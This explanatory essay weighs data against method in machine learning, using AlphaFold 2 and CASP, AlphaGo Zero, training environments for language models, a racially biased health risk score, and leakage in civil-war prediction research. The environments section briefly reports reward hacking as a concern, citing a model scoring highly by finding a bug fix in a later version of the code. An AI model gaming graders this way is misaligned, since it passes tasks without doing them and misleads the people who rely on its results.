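Teams that predict the shapes of proteins have mostly trained on the same public archive, whereas developers of language models can choose among many collections of text. This makes AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a contest in 2020, a useful case for separating the effect of the method from that of the data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is a harder case for anyone who thinks data matters more than method, because in 2017 it learned the board game Go without any examples from people.

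### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can quickly read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, but finding one shape by experiment takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 biologists had found the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known sequences. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence.

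A protein usually settles into the arrangement with the lowest energy, so physics ought to be enough to predict its structure. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, explain why this rarely works in practice. Simulations of the forces between atoms had folded only small proteins, of 10 to 80 amino acids, and a chain of 100 would need about 10^52 years to find its structure by trying shapes at random.

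Comparing versions of a protein from related species can give clues to its folded shape. Researchers write the slightly different sequences one under another to make a multiple sequence alignment. If the 85th amino acid tends to differ wherever the 20th does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one had to fit a change in the other. A prediction program can therefore learn from known structures and also search large sequence databases to build an alignment for each protein, both in training and in use.

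### An archive and a blind contest

The structures come from the Protein Data Bank, which began in 1971 with seven and now holds more than 250,000. *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* describes it as the first open-access digital data resource in biology. About 60,000 scientists have contributed, according to *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*, and anyone may use the data free and without restriction.

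Keeping the archive going took a lot of unglamorous work. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* recounts how scientists pressed to make depositing structures the custom and then a condition of publication, which journals and grant agencies enforce. By the mid-1990s the archive had thousands of entries but an uncertain future, according to the obituary *Phil Bourne (1953–2026)*, and a group that Bourne helped to form took over its management in 1999. One of the group's first big jobs was to fix inconsistent formats and names in old entries. *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis* credits this clean-up with making the data reliable and machine-readable.

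The shared test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since John Moult and others founded it in 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have just solved but not yet released, give out only the sequences, and typically allow three weeks for predictions. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to judge the 2020 round, call the test doubly blind in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), because the teams can't see the answers and the judges don't know whose predictions they are marking.

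The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula. Judges lay the predicted chain over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 50% land within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 81.25. As a rule of thumb, 70 means the overall fold is right, and 90 means the atomic details are right too.

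Bouatta and colleagues report the best median scores in three successive contests. The hardest targets are those with no detectable relative among the known structures.

| Contest | Best program | Hardest targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | Several close rivals | About 40 | Not given |
| CASP13, 2018 | First AlphaFold | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| CASP14, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87 | 92.4 |

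In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) also reports the judges' ranking, which adds up how far each team was from the average on every target. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 90.8. DeepMind's researchers intervened by hand on a few targets, but they later improved the automatic system until it did as well without intervention.

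### The same archive, one jump

Without the structures that laboratories had deposited in the Protein Data Bank over decades, AlphaFold 2 would have had no correct answers to learn from. CASP also tests predictions against structures from the same laboratories. The archive helped to define the problem as well. Jumper and colleagues trained the network to produce the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which Bouatta and colleagues interpret as the shape a protein takes under the conditions in which it is likely to crystallise. DeepMind could therefore leave aside the older question of how a protein gets to its shape. This framing may also have made some predictions worse. Two of AlphaFold 2's five poor results at CASP14 were on structures that experimenters had solved without crystals, though those experimental structures may simply have been less accurate.

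The case for the method is that AlphaFold 2 improved greatly with almost no new structures to learn from. It trained on structures released by 30 April 2018, nearly all of which were available to the teams in that year's CASP contest, including DeepMind's own. Between the 2018 and 2020 contests, the best median score on the hardest targets rose from 58.9 to 87. Most of the sequences were available to rivals as well. DeepMind used a custom-made database of 2.2 billion sequences, called BFD, but it was public and several other CASP teams used it. Of the 146 entries in 2020, only AlphaFold 2 made such a large improvement.

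DeepMind changed how the program gets from an alignment to a shape. The first AlphaFold reduced each alignment to summary statistics, predicted the distance between every pair of amino acids, and then searched for a shape to fit those distances, which could contradict one another. AlphaFold 2 takes the alignment itself as input and outputs the positions of the atoms. It keeps one table for the alignment and another for pairs of amino acids, and each updates the other in 48 successive blocks. Updates to the pair table work on triangles of amino acids, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. In a step called recycling, the program feeds its output back through the network up to three more times. Because the whole system is one network, training can use the error in the final shape to adjust every part of it.

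Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed DeepMind's paper before publication, estimated in the blog post *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to get as far. This is one expert's guess, and AlQuraishi had earlier guessed ten years, while a friend guessed two. AlQuraishi had expected to find that DeepMind relied on brute computing power, but concluded almost the opposite. Training took about 11 days on 128 of Google's specialised chip cores. AlQuraishi thought universities would find the professional software engineering hardest to copy, and that doesn't fit neatly under either data or method.

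### What the ablations can and can't divide

Jumper and colleagues removed AlphaFold 2's components one at a time and concluded that many different mechanisms contribute to its accuracy. AlQuraishi was shocked by how little some removals mattered. Removing the module that processes the protein's three-dimensional shape changed the results very little, and AlQuraishi read the results for removing recycling the same way. Removing both reduced accuracy a lot, because each could largely compensate for the loss of the other.

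The same is true of the sequence databases. Jumper and colleagues ran the CASP14 proteins again with the same trained networks but fewer sequences to search. The mean score fell by 0.4 points without BFD, by 0.7 without MGnify, another collection of sequences gathered largely from environmental samples, and by 6.1 without either. Removing one database at a time therefore understates their combined contribution, since the separate drops add up to only 1.1 points. In the spam filter example, removing one thing at a time overstated the contributions because the new data and the new method strengthened each other.

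Despite the average, most proteins hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. Accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and sequences beyond about 100 add little. So most proteins already had enough data, but accuracy for a minority depended on how much they had.

One CASP14 target, a large enzyme that the organisers had also split into nine parts, shows this with the network held fixed. When DeepMind's team searched for relatives of each part separately, the predictions averaged 67.4. Searching with the whole sequence found many more relatives for some parts, and the average rose to 81.6. The worst part went from 16.6 to 76.2. The team then fixed a related weakness by training on longer stretches of protein. The improved system averaged 86.5 without any special handling, a smaller gain than the better input had given. For predicting a single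 structure, *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* similarly recommends that users stay with AlphaFold 2 and put more effort into the alignment.

DeepMind also used the method to make data. A first version of the network predicted shapes for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure. DeepMind then trained a new network on a mix of 75% predicted structures and 25% real ones, and accuracy improved considerably. Banko and Brill's classifiers had gained little from training on text they had labeled themselves, because the labels repeated their mistakes. DeepMind, by contrast, kept only confident predictions and made the second network's task harder by hiding parts of the input. If we count training examples, this gain came from data, although no one had done a new experiment.

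### Retraining with a hundredth of the structures

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's trained network but not its training code or the alignments used to train it. Other researchers rebuilt the alignments, and *OpenProteinSet* (2023) reports that a copy trained on them averaged 73.8 on CASP15 targets against 74.6 for the original, a difference well within the margin of error. With a working copy, Ahdritz, Bouatta, AlQuraishi and colleagues (*OpenFold*, 2024) could study how many training structures the design needs.

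They retrained the network on random samples of the roughly 132,000 protein chains, and on samples with whole families of shapes removed. The network reaches about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of training, so they saved compute by stopping each run at about 7,000 steps. Their score, lDDT, measures from 0 to 1 how well the distances between nearby atoms match the real structure. The test proteins include many topologies, or broad types of fold.

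| Training structures | Chains | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| All | About 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | Over 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 10% of topologies | About 6,400 | 0.678 |
| 5% of topologies | About 2,000 | 0.567 |

The last 122,000 chains added about 0.02. Variety mattered more than the number of chains. Training on 2,000 chains from a few kinds of fold gave worse results than training on 1,000 chosen at random, and 6,400 chains from a tenth of the folds gave worse results than 5,000 chosen at random. This is a good argument for an archive where thousands of laboratories contribute whatever they happen to be studying.

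Ahdritz and colleagues compare the new design's score of 0.64 on 1,000 structures with the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP13, after training on more than 100,000 chains. They conclude that the new design is 100 times as data-efficient, and that better architecture can matter more than larger datasets where data are expensive. Separating the effects of method and data requires four results, and three are available. Replacing the new method with the old one, on all the structures, lowers the score by 0.21. Keeping the new method but cutting the structures to 1,000 lowers it by 0.19. Nobody has reported the old method's score on 1,000 structures, which would show how much of the gain depends on having both the new method and the full set of structures.

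The two losses are less comparable than they look, partly because the scores come from different tests. The first AlphaFold was scored on CASP targets, which organisers choose to be difficult, while the retrained networks predicted recently solved structures. Bouatta and colleagues point out that a recent structure picked at random is usually easier than a CASP target. The first AlphaFold would probably have scored higher than 0.62 on the same test, so 0.21 probably overstates the method's share. The short training runs also limit the comparison. A fully trained version reached 0.902, and nobody knows how close a network trained on 10,000 structures could have come with a full run.

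The biggest caveat, which Ahdritz and colleagues raise themselves, is that they cut the structures by 99% but left the sequences alone, so each of the 1,000 chains still came with an alignment from enormous databases. Alignments contain a good deal of structural information, and early methods used them to find which amino acids touch without learning from any known structures. The experiment therefore shows that the number of known structures had stopped being the main limit, but it can't show that data in general had. The Protein Data Bank already had thousands of entries by the mid-1990s, but nobody could have trained AlphaFold 2 then because the sequence databases and chips it depends on did not exist.

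More structures also help in unusual cases. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts both. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* attributes this to memorised examples, because OpenFold's training set contained both shapes of every protein in the study. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested the same explanation with a version of the network trained on fewer structures. For such proteins, the archive's contents matter more than how efficiently the network learns.

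In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (December 2026), Zheng and 15 colleagues instead withheld data at the time of prediction. They asked general-purpose coding agents to predict CASP16 structures without any specialised neural network. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT of 56.9 when it could search sequence and structure databases, more than double the 24.1 it averaged when it couldn't. Even with the databases, the agents scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's newer program, on proteins with no similar known structure. The lower average may also depend on data, since the models may have seen structures in training. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that the models do rely on remembered structures.

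毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories at CASP17 in late 2026. The team worked on both data and method. Its system uses a wider range of evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel and then picks among their candidates.

### Go without human games

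Go has around 10^170 possible positions, far too many to search. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, was first trained on millions of moves by human experts, according to Scientific American, and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a training loop that begins with random play. A neural network takes a board position and outputs likely moves and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses this output to look ahead and choose a stronger move than the network would choose alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's moves and the eventual winner, which improves the next round of search.

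*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A second version, with a larger network and 40 days of training, outperformed Master, a later AlphaGo that had beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie.

The match tested several changes at once, so it doesn't prove that human data were useless or even harmful, though it is often taken as proof. Besides training without human games, AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of two, saw only the stones on the board instead of hand-designed features, and stopped relying on fast random games to judge positions. Silver and Hassabis credit the algorithm above all. A fair test of the human games would train the new algorithm with and without them. The match does establish that a program can become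 superhuman at Go with no human examples, so a collected dataset wasn't necessary.

Instead of human games, AlphaGo Zero relied on rules that determine which moves are legal, a simulator that can play them out exactly with little computation, and a clear winner at the end of every game. Together these give the learner correct feedback on any position it reaches. All three were indispensable, but Go programmers had had them for decades, so they don't explain why this program succeeded when it did. The Protein Data Bank likewise doesn't explain why DeepMind won the CASP protein-structure competition in 2020.

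In 2017, Silver and Hassabis named protein folding as a problem that techniques similar to AlphaGo Zero's might solve. But no simulator can compute the true shape of a large protein fast enough for a program to practise against it, and by mid-2021 DeepMind had not disclosed any version of AlphaFold that used reinforcement learning. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein shapes that people had measured one at a time.

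### Does an environment count as data?

Morris's list of breakthroughs includes automatic checkers as a source of data, and by the same reasoning the rules of Go would be one too. This reasoning has some merit, because a Go simulator fills the role that examples fill elsewhere, and researchers can't proceed without one. But if anything that supplies feedback is data, the claim that data come first is true by definition, because every learner needs feedback.

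As with the Atari games, the rules and the score are part of the problem framing. The millions of games that AlphaGo Zero played are data in the ordinary sense, but the method produced them using compute. The version that beat Master learned from the same rules and score as the three-day version, and improved on it with a larger network and more training. On this reading, Go is an exception to the ordering of data before method, because the framing was already settled and a new method produced the data from it.

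The environments that companies now use to train language models are a less clear-cut case, because people have to write them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. An environment is the setting a model acts in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. A task is an instruction plus a grader, which might run tests or ask another model to mark the answer against a rubric. In a copy of a travel site, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks.

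A set of tasks is a collection of examples that people made for training, so it fits the definition of a dataset. The copied program around it is closer to the Go simulator. Companies also trade the tasks much like labeled data. Firms that used to sell human labels, including Surge and Mercor, now sell environments, as do more than 35 specialist companies counted by SemiAnalysis. Buyers turn successful attempts at the tasks into ordinary training examples for the model to imitate.

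Several interviewees said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, and exclusive rights multiply a price by four or five. Total spending is less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that the company spends tens of millions a year, with growth of three to five times into 2026. Both figures could be right, since the first describes plans and the second describes existing contracts.

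Even the larger figure is small next to spending on compute. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. By one estimate, a laboratory spends around $2,400 on compute to train with each task, which is more than most tasks cost. A badly made task therefore wastes more money on compute than the laboratory saved by having it written cheaply, so laboratories have a reason to pay for good ones.

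A task's quality depends heavily on its grader and on the model that will do it. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the work, for instance by finding the fix for a bug in a later version of the same code. Difficulty also matters, because a model that always fails or always succeeds gets the same score on every attempt and has nothing to learn from comparing them. Several buyers want the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of attempts. An ImageNet photograph kept the same label throughout its use, but a task can become useless for training as the model improves.

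## A health risk score and leaked test data: when framing or evaluation decides

ImageNet, CASP and Go all gave researchers a sensible target and a fair test, so the disputes about them are mostly about data and method. Many projects lack one or the other. A score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care had plenty of data and a standard method, but the wrong target. Several papers on predicting civil wars, all in leading journals, had unfair tests because information from the test data had leaked into training.

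### A score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, these products score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these products at an academic hospital. Companies usually keep this kind of software secret, but the team had its inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict and the patients' later health records.

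The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the next year. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

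This happened because the manufacturer trained the software to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. Nobody can measure health needs directly, so cost served as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. Sicker people usually cost more, but cost also depends on whether a sick person gets treated. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to have the same expected cost, and therefore the same score.

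The score was fair as a forecast of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But checking the score against cost can't reveal the problem, because cost was also the proxy used in training, so choosing the wrong target can spoil the evaluation as well as the model. The Society of Actuaries had also judged accuracy by cost when it compared ten widely used products, including this one.

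### Changing only the target

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest in data kept out of training.

| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
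|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others, so a developer could have defended any of them on the usual measures of accuracy. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

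In a simulation from the same work, removing the bias raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so it measures the size of the disparity and does not predict what retraining would achieve.

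Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. Working with Obermeyer's team, the manufacturer kept the patients, inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

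### Is the label part of the data?

Someone who puts data first could cite this case as support. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers don't need a new way of fitting models, but must change "the data we feed the algorithm", specifically the labels. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, however, lists the same mistake under "model definition and design" and calls it label bias.

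The checklist's description fits better here. The hospital's records already included both costs and diagnoses, so the team collected no new data and only chose a different quantity to predict. More records of the same kind would not have helped, because even a model that predicted costs almost perfectly would still rank Black patients below equally sick White patients. If "data" includes the choice of what to predict, the claim that data come first is close to true by definition, as it was when the rules of Go counted as data.

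But the fix depended on having records of illness. A company with only billing totals would have had to collect a new dataset to get the better label. People who rarely see a doctor may also have undiagnosed illnesses, so a model trained to predict diagnoses could still underrate their needs. Avoiding this would require deciding what to measure and collecting new data.

Starting from the data can even cause the framing mistake. Insurance claims record costs accurately for every patient, so cost is convenient to predict. Keogh's advice to look for problems and data together partly guards against this, because it makes researchers ask whether the data fit the question. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS now requires a statement of which claims each dataset supports, and cost records support claims about spending much better than claims about illness.

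### How answers leak into a test

Even with the right target, a model's test score can be wrong, usually because of data leakage, in which a model gets information in training that it would not have in real use. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) sort leakage into eight types under three headings: the researcher fails to keep the training and test data apart, the model uses inputs it should not have, or the test data don't represent the cases the claim is about.

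*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) uses a simulation to show how failing to keep training and test data apart can inflate a score. In a simplified version, a researcher has 1,000 records of a civil war starting and 1,000 of peace. One economic indicator averages 1 in the war records and 0 in the peace records, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The two groups overlap heavily, so even the best rule, which predicts war whenever the indicator is above 0.5, is right only 69% of the time.

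Now suppose that 95% of the indicator's values are missing, and the researcher fills the gaps in the training and test records together. The program that fills them uses every other column, including the one that records whether a war started. In the simplest case, it fills each gap with 1 in war records and 0 in peace records. The rule then gets every filled-in record right, because the filled-in value is a copy of the answer, and it gets 69% of the others right. Its test score is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 69%, or about 98%. In real use nobody knows the answer yet, so the rule can only guess when the value is missing. It is right about 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 69% of the time, or 51%.

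Leakage can also come through an improper input, and keeping the training and test data apart doesn't prevent it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are of wars starting, and one column gives the estimated length of the war, which is blank if none started. A model that predicts war whenever the column is filled in will score 100% on any test drawn from these records. But when a forecaster uses the model for next year, the column is blank for every country, so the model predicts peace everywhere and misses every war. It will still be 98% accurate if wars are as rare next year, just as the spam filter that let everything through was 90% accurate.

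### Civil war prediction

Both mistakes occurred in published research. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to explain civil wars, and after 2015 several papers claimed that more complex models, such as random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, predicted them far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers from 2016 to 2021 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Leakage caused errors in four of them, the only four that claimed complex models were better. All four appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

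Three of the four papers measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen war a higher risk than a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the best complex model and the best logistic regression in each paper, before and after Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the errors.

| Paper | Complex, reported | Complex, corrected | Logistic, reported | Logistic, corrected |
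|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Yu Wang, 2019 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The complex models' lead disappeared in the first two papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the third. In the first paper, Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, using the column that recorded whether a war started. More than 95% of the test values were missing, including every value for 70 of the 90 inputs.

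The leak helped the random forest more than the logistic regression. The filled-in values for peaceful cases clustered in a narrow range, which a forest can learn to recognise. A logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so it can learn only that risk rises or falls as the value increases. Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison shows why a flawed test can rank methods incorrectly even when it is used for all of them.

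The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, used inputs that were proxies for the outcome, such as other researchers' counts of the civil wars then in progress. Its boosted decision trees had a reported accuracy of 99.0%, which fell to 97.4% after correction. Predicting that each country would repeat its previous year's outcome was 97.5% accurate. The abstract also misdescribed the task as predicting the start of a war. The target was whether a war was under way, which usually doesn't change from one year to the next.

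The first error spread through reuse. Colaresi and Mahmood used the filled-in data that Muchlinski and colleagues had released, and so did Wang in a critique of the Muchlinski paper. Neither Wang nor the other published critics noticed the leak. The case for the impact of datasets rests largely on reuse, but reuse also passes a dataset's faults on to everyone who builds on it.

Fixing the leakage leaves other problems with the data. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that correcting the errors does not mean they endorse testing on a dataset with 95% of its values missing. Wars are also rare, which makes any test imprecise. One of the 12 papers, which had no leakage, reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set in which only 11 wars started, and the true value could plausibly lie between 0.66 and 0.95. With so few wars, better evaluation would require more data.

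### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, based on 22 earlier reviews. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews, by its last update in May 2024. They consider these totals a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

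The list is a poor guide to how often leakage occurs in any one field. One review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers, supplies nearly a quarter of the total, while a neuroimaging review found them in only 18 of 122. Most of the fields are medical, and in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this is because medical researchers check one another's work more carefully. Leakage also occurs in prominent papers. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

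How much leakage inflates a score depends on the type of leakage. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran the same analyses with and without deliberate leaks on 2,047 tabular datasets. Rescaling the columns before splitting the data, which textbooks often warn against, changed AUC by at most 0.005. Choosing among several models by their test scores added 0.040 on average, and reporting the best score from ten random starting points added 0.045. These effects are small beside the 0.30 that Muchlinski's random forest lost, because Roth's datasets were mostly ordinary and few real mistakes copy the answers into the inputs as thoroughly as Muchlinski's did.

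Roth also tested what happens when copies of test records get into the training data. The effect was smallest for naive Bayes, a simple method, and largest for decision trees, which can memorise individual records. Researchers can cause the same problem when they balance a dataset by adding copies of its rare cases, or synthetic cases that closely resemble them. Splitting the data before adding these cases avoids this. If researchers add them first, as *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) explains, near-identical records end up in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by memorising them.

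More data fixes some of these faults. In Roth's experiments, the gain from picking a lucky starting point vanished once a dataset had 5,000 records, because chance differences between scores shrink as the test set grows. But more data doesn't help when a column gives away the answer, since the column gives it away however many records there are.

Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy is a form with 21 questions that asks researchers to justify how they separated the data, why each input is legitimate and why the test represents the cases they care about. They applied it to the four civil war papers and found that it would have caught every error in them. A reader still can't confirm the answers without the code and data. They also recommend shared tests with hidden answers, like those of ImageNet and CASP. In most scientific work, the person building the model has the whole dataset from the start.

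### Order of work and order of importance

The manufacturer corrected the health risk score by changing its target, and Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks by changing how they filled in missing values and removing some inputs. Neither correction needed new records or a new algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with a ranking that puts framing and evaluation below data in importance. The ranking may still be right about where the largest gains come from, since a model can't learn what its data don't contain, even with a better target. But the wrong target or a leaked test can cancel the value of good data, and in the hospital's case the wrong target steered care away from people who needed it.

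Evaluation also has a special importance, because nobody can tell how much the data or the method contributed until the test is sound. Muchlinski and colleagues' results looked like evidence for a better method, and anyone who used those scores to assign credit would have given random forests credit they didn't deserve.

Evaluation starts before training. A team can't score a model until it has one, but it has to decide beforehand which records to set aside for testing and work out which inputs will be available in real use.

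## Factory inspection: applying the ordering to a project

Most engineers choosing between working on the data and working on the model have a model that isn't good enough yet and a few weeks to improve it. The best-known argument for working on the data comes from Andrew Ng, who led the founding team of the deep-learning group Google Brain and later founded Landing AI, which sells factory inspection software. He made it in a March 2021 talk, using a steel plant as the main example.

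### Two weeks on the labels

The plant wanted software to find 39 kinds of defect in photographs of steel sheets. Its target was 90% accuracy, and its system reached 76.2% (Dovidavicius, 2022, *Data-Centric AI*). According to Ng (2021), in *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, a few teams spent months trying other network designs and settings on the plant's data and got no improvement. Then one of Ng's engineers worked on the data for about two weeks and raised accuracy to 93.1%, which removed about 70% of the errors.

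Ng's example of what the engineer fixed is the labeling of a defect called a foreign particle, which here meant specks of lubricant. Two people marked the specks with boxes in different styles. Either style was reasonable, but the network was trained on both, with nothing to indicate which one to follow. The engineer noticed and got both people to use the same style.

This repair can explain only a small part of the 16.9-point gain, because about 30 of the roughly 10,000 images showed the defect. If accuracy is the share of images classified correctly, fixing those 30 adds at most 0.3 points. If it is an average over the 39 kinds of defect, fixing one kind adds at most 2.6. The rest must have come from other repairs, which Ng doesn't itemise.

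The gains in Ng's other two examples were smaller. Better data added about 3 points in a solar panel project and less than half a point in a surface inspection project, while work on the model added almost nothing in either.

A company founder picked all three cases to promote an approach that the company sells tools for. Landing AI's *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), a sales document, reports that the data team also spent some of its time (less than 10%) on the model, so the comparison was not quite clean. Nobody matched the competing teams for time or skill. It is also unclear whether the engineer corrected the labels of the test images, in which case some of the gain could come from a fairer test rather than a better network.

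Inconsistent labels can make a test misleading. Ng's letter *Data-Centric AI Development* gives the example of people who transcribe the hesitation "um" one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. Two people will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the clips, while a program that always writes the more common version will match a person on 70%. The program seems to transcribe better than people, but it has only learned which spelling is more common.

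The claim also has a limit, which people who repeat the steel story tend to leave out. *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, which Ng wrote on the day of the March talk, applies the claim especially to datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples. Ng had also worked at consumer internet companies with 100 million images, where an algorithm can average out a lot of noise.

### Improving the data while the model stays fixed

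Ng's method starts by making the labels consistent. Two people label the same sample of images separately, and the engineer looks for the cases where they disagree. The engineer uses these cases to find unclear instructions rather than to take a vote, then rewrites the instructions with examples of borderline cases and repeats the process until people agree. Manufacturers keep these instructions in a "defect book".

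Suppose inspectors label pictures of scratched pills "fine" or "defective". If an engineer sorts the pictures by scratch length and the labels flip back and forth, no clear rule connects the picture to the label. Picking a cut-off, such as 2.5 mm, creates one. Ng supports this with a result from learning theory. With *m* training examples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m* when the labels are noisy, but in proportion to 1/*m* when a clear rule fits them. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many examples in the noisy case and only 10 times as many in the clean one. The exponents that Viering and Loog report show that real networks usually learn more slowly than either formula implies, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

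Choosing the cut-off is also a framing decision, as Ng says, because it settles what the software should count as a defect. Almost any standard is better than none for the learning algorithm, but the manufacturer needs the right one. If customers send back pills with 2 mm scratches, the 2.5 mm rule is wrong even if inspectors apply it consistently.

The next step is error analysis. The engineer trains the model, counts its mistakes by category, and works on the category with the most room for improvement by checking its labels, refocusing the camera, or collecting more pictures of that defect. Ng also advises throwing out bad examples, such as blurred pictures. This is riskier, because the factory's camera will still produce blurred pictures after the model is in use.

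### What more controlled tests found

In another of the letters, *Data-Centric AI Development*, Ng proposed contests in which everyone uses the same code and competes to improve the data. In the first, entrants improved a set of handwritten Roman numerals. The winners reached 85%, up from a baseline of 64%, according to appliedAI's *DataPerf, Benchmarks for Data-Centric AI Development*. In a later contest for models that reason about images, according to the AI company Oumi, the best team raised a fixed model's accuracy from 38.8% to 46.1%, while the runner-up reached 42.1%. These contests show that better data helps a given model and that some teams are much better at finding it. They can't show that data beats method, because nobody was allowed to change the method.

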